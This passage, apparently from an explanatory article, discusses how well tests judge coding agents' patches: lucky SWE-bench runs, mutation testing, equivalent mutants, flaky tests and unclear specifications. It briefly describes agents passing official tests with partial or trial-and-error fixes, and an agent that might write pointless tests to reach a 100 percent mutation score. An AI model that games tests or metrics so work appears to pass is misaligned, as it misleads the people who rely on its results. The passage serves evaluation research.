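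They applied this to 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these runs, 10.7 percent were lucky, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1. A high success rate didn't guarantee a low rate of lucky runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 77.3 percent of its attempts, but 18.7 percent of those successes were lucky.

A lucky run's patch may still be correct. Of the 122 lucky runs, 42 reached a passing patch through repeated attempts, 41 seemed to contain only part of the fix, and 19 were short and included no checking. Another 15 took an unusual approach that the researchers consider valid, and five explored far more than they needed to. The program assigned these categories, so its label doesn't prove that the 41 apparently incomplete fixes are wrong, but they are good candidates for stronger tests. The map may also include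 wrong fixes, because it comes from runs that passed the same official tests.

### The cost of mutants and unreliable tests

Mutation testing can be slow because it runs the tests once for every mutant. With 120 mutants and a ten-minute test suite, one machine needs 20 hours. Placing mutants only in the lines that a patch changed reduces the work. Goel and colleagues did this in their study of oversized patches.

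Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, also behave like the original on every valid input. For example, `max(1, math.ceil(abs(total) / size))` differs from the full fix only for negative totals, and a site can't have a negative number of articles, so no fair test can catch it. If this mutant stays in the count, even excellent tests score below 100 percent, and an agent told to reach 100 percent might add a pointless test on −25 articles. No general method can find every equivalent mutant, so a person has to inspect some of the surviving mutants.

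Flaky tests cause the opposite error. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or on a live database. One that fails at random once in 20 runs will appear to catch about four of 74 mutants that it can't detect. Egashira and colleagues run each test three times on the correct program and remove any whose result changes. That helps, but a test that fails once in 20 runs would still pass all three runs about 86 percent of the time.

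### Requirements that no test can settle

All these checks depend on someone knowing the right answer. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their detailed specifications with the developers' own documentation for 30 programs, the share of mutants Sol's tests caught fell from 25.5 to 4.0 percent. More of its tests also failed on the correct program, often because the documentation didn't describe the behaviour they checked.

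Sometimes a test contradicts the stated purpose of a task. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a tool that looks for such conflicts and tries to prove them. On 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub issues, the tool wrongly reported no conflict in one and reached no verdict on 12.

A bug report may also leave a question open, such as what `last_page` should do with −5 articles. Running more tests won't show what the site's owner wants. An agent can ask about the case in its final message instead of choosing an answer and writing a test that requires it.
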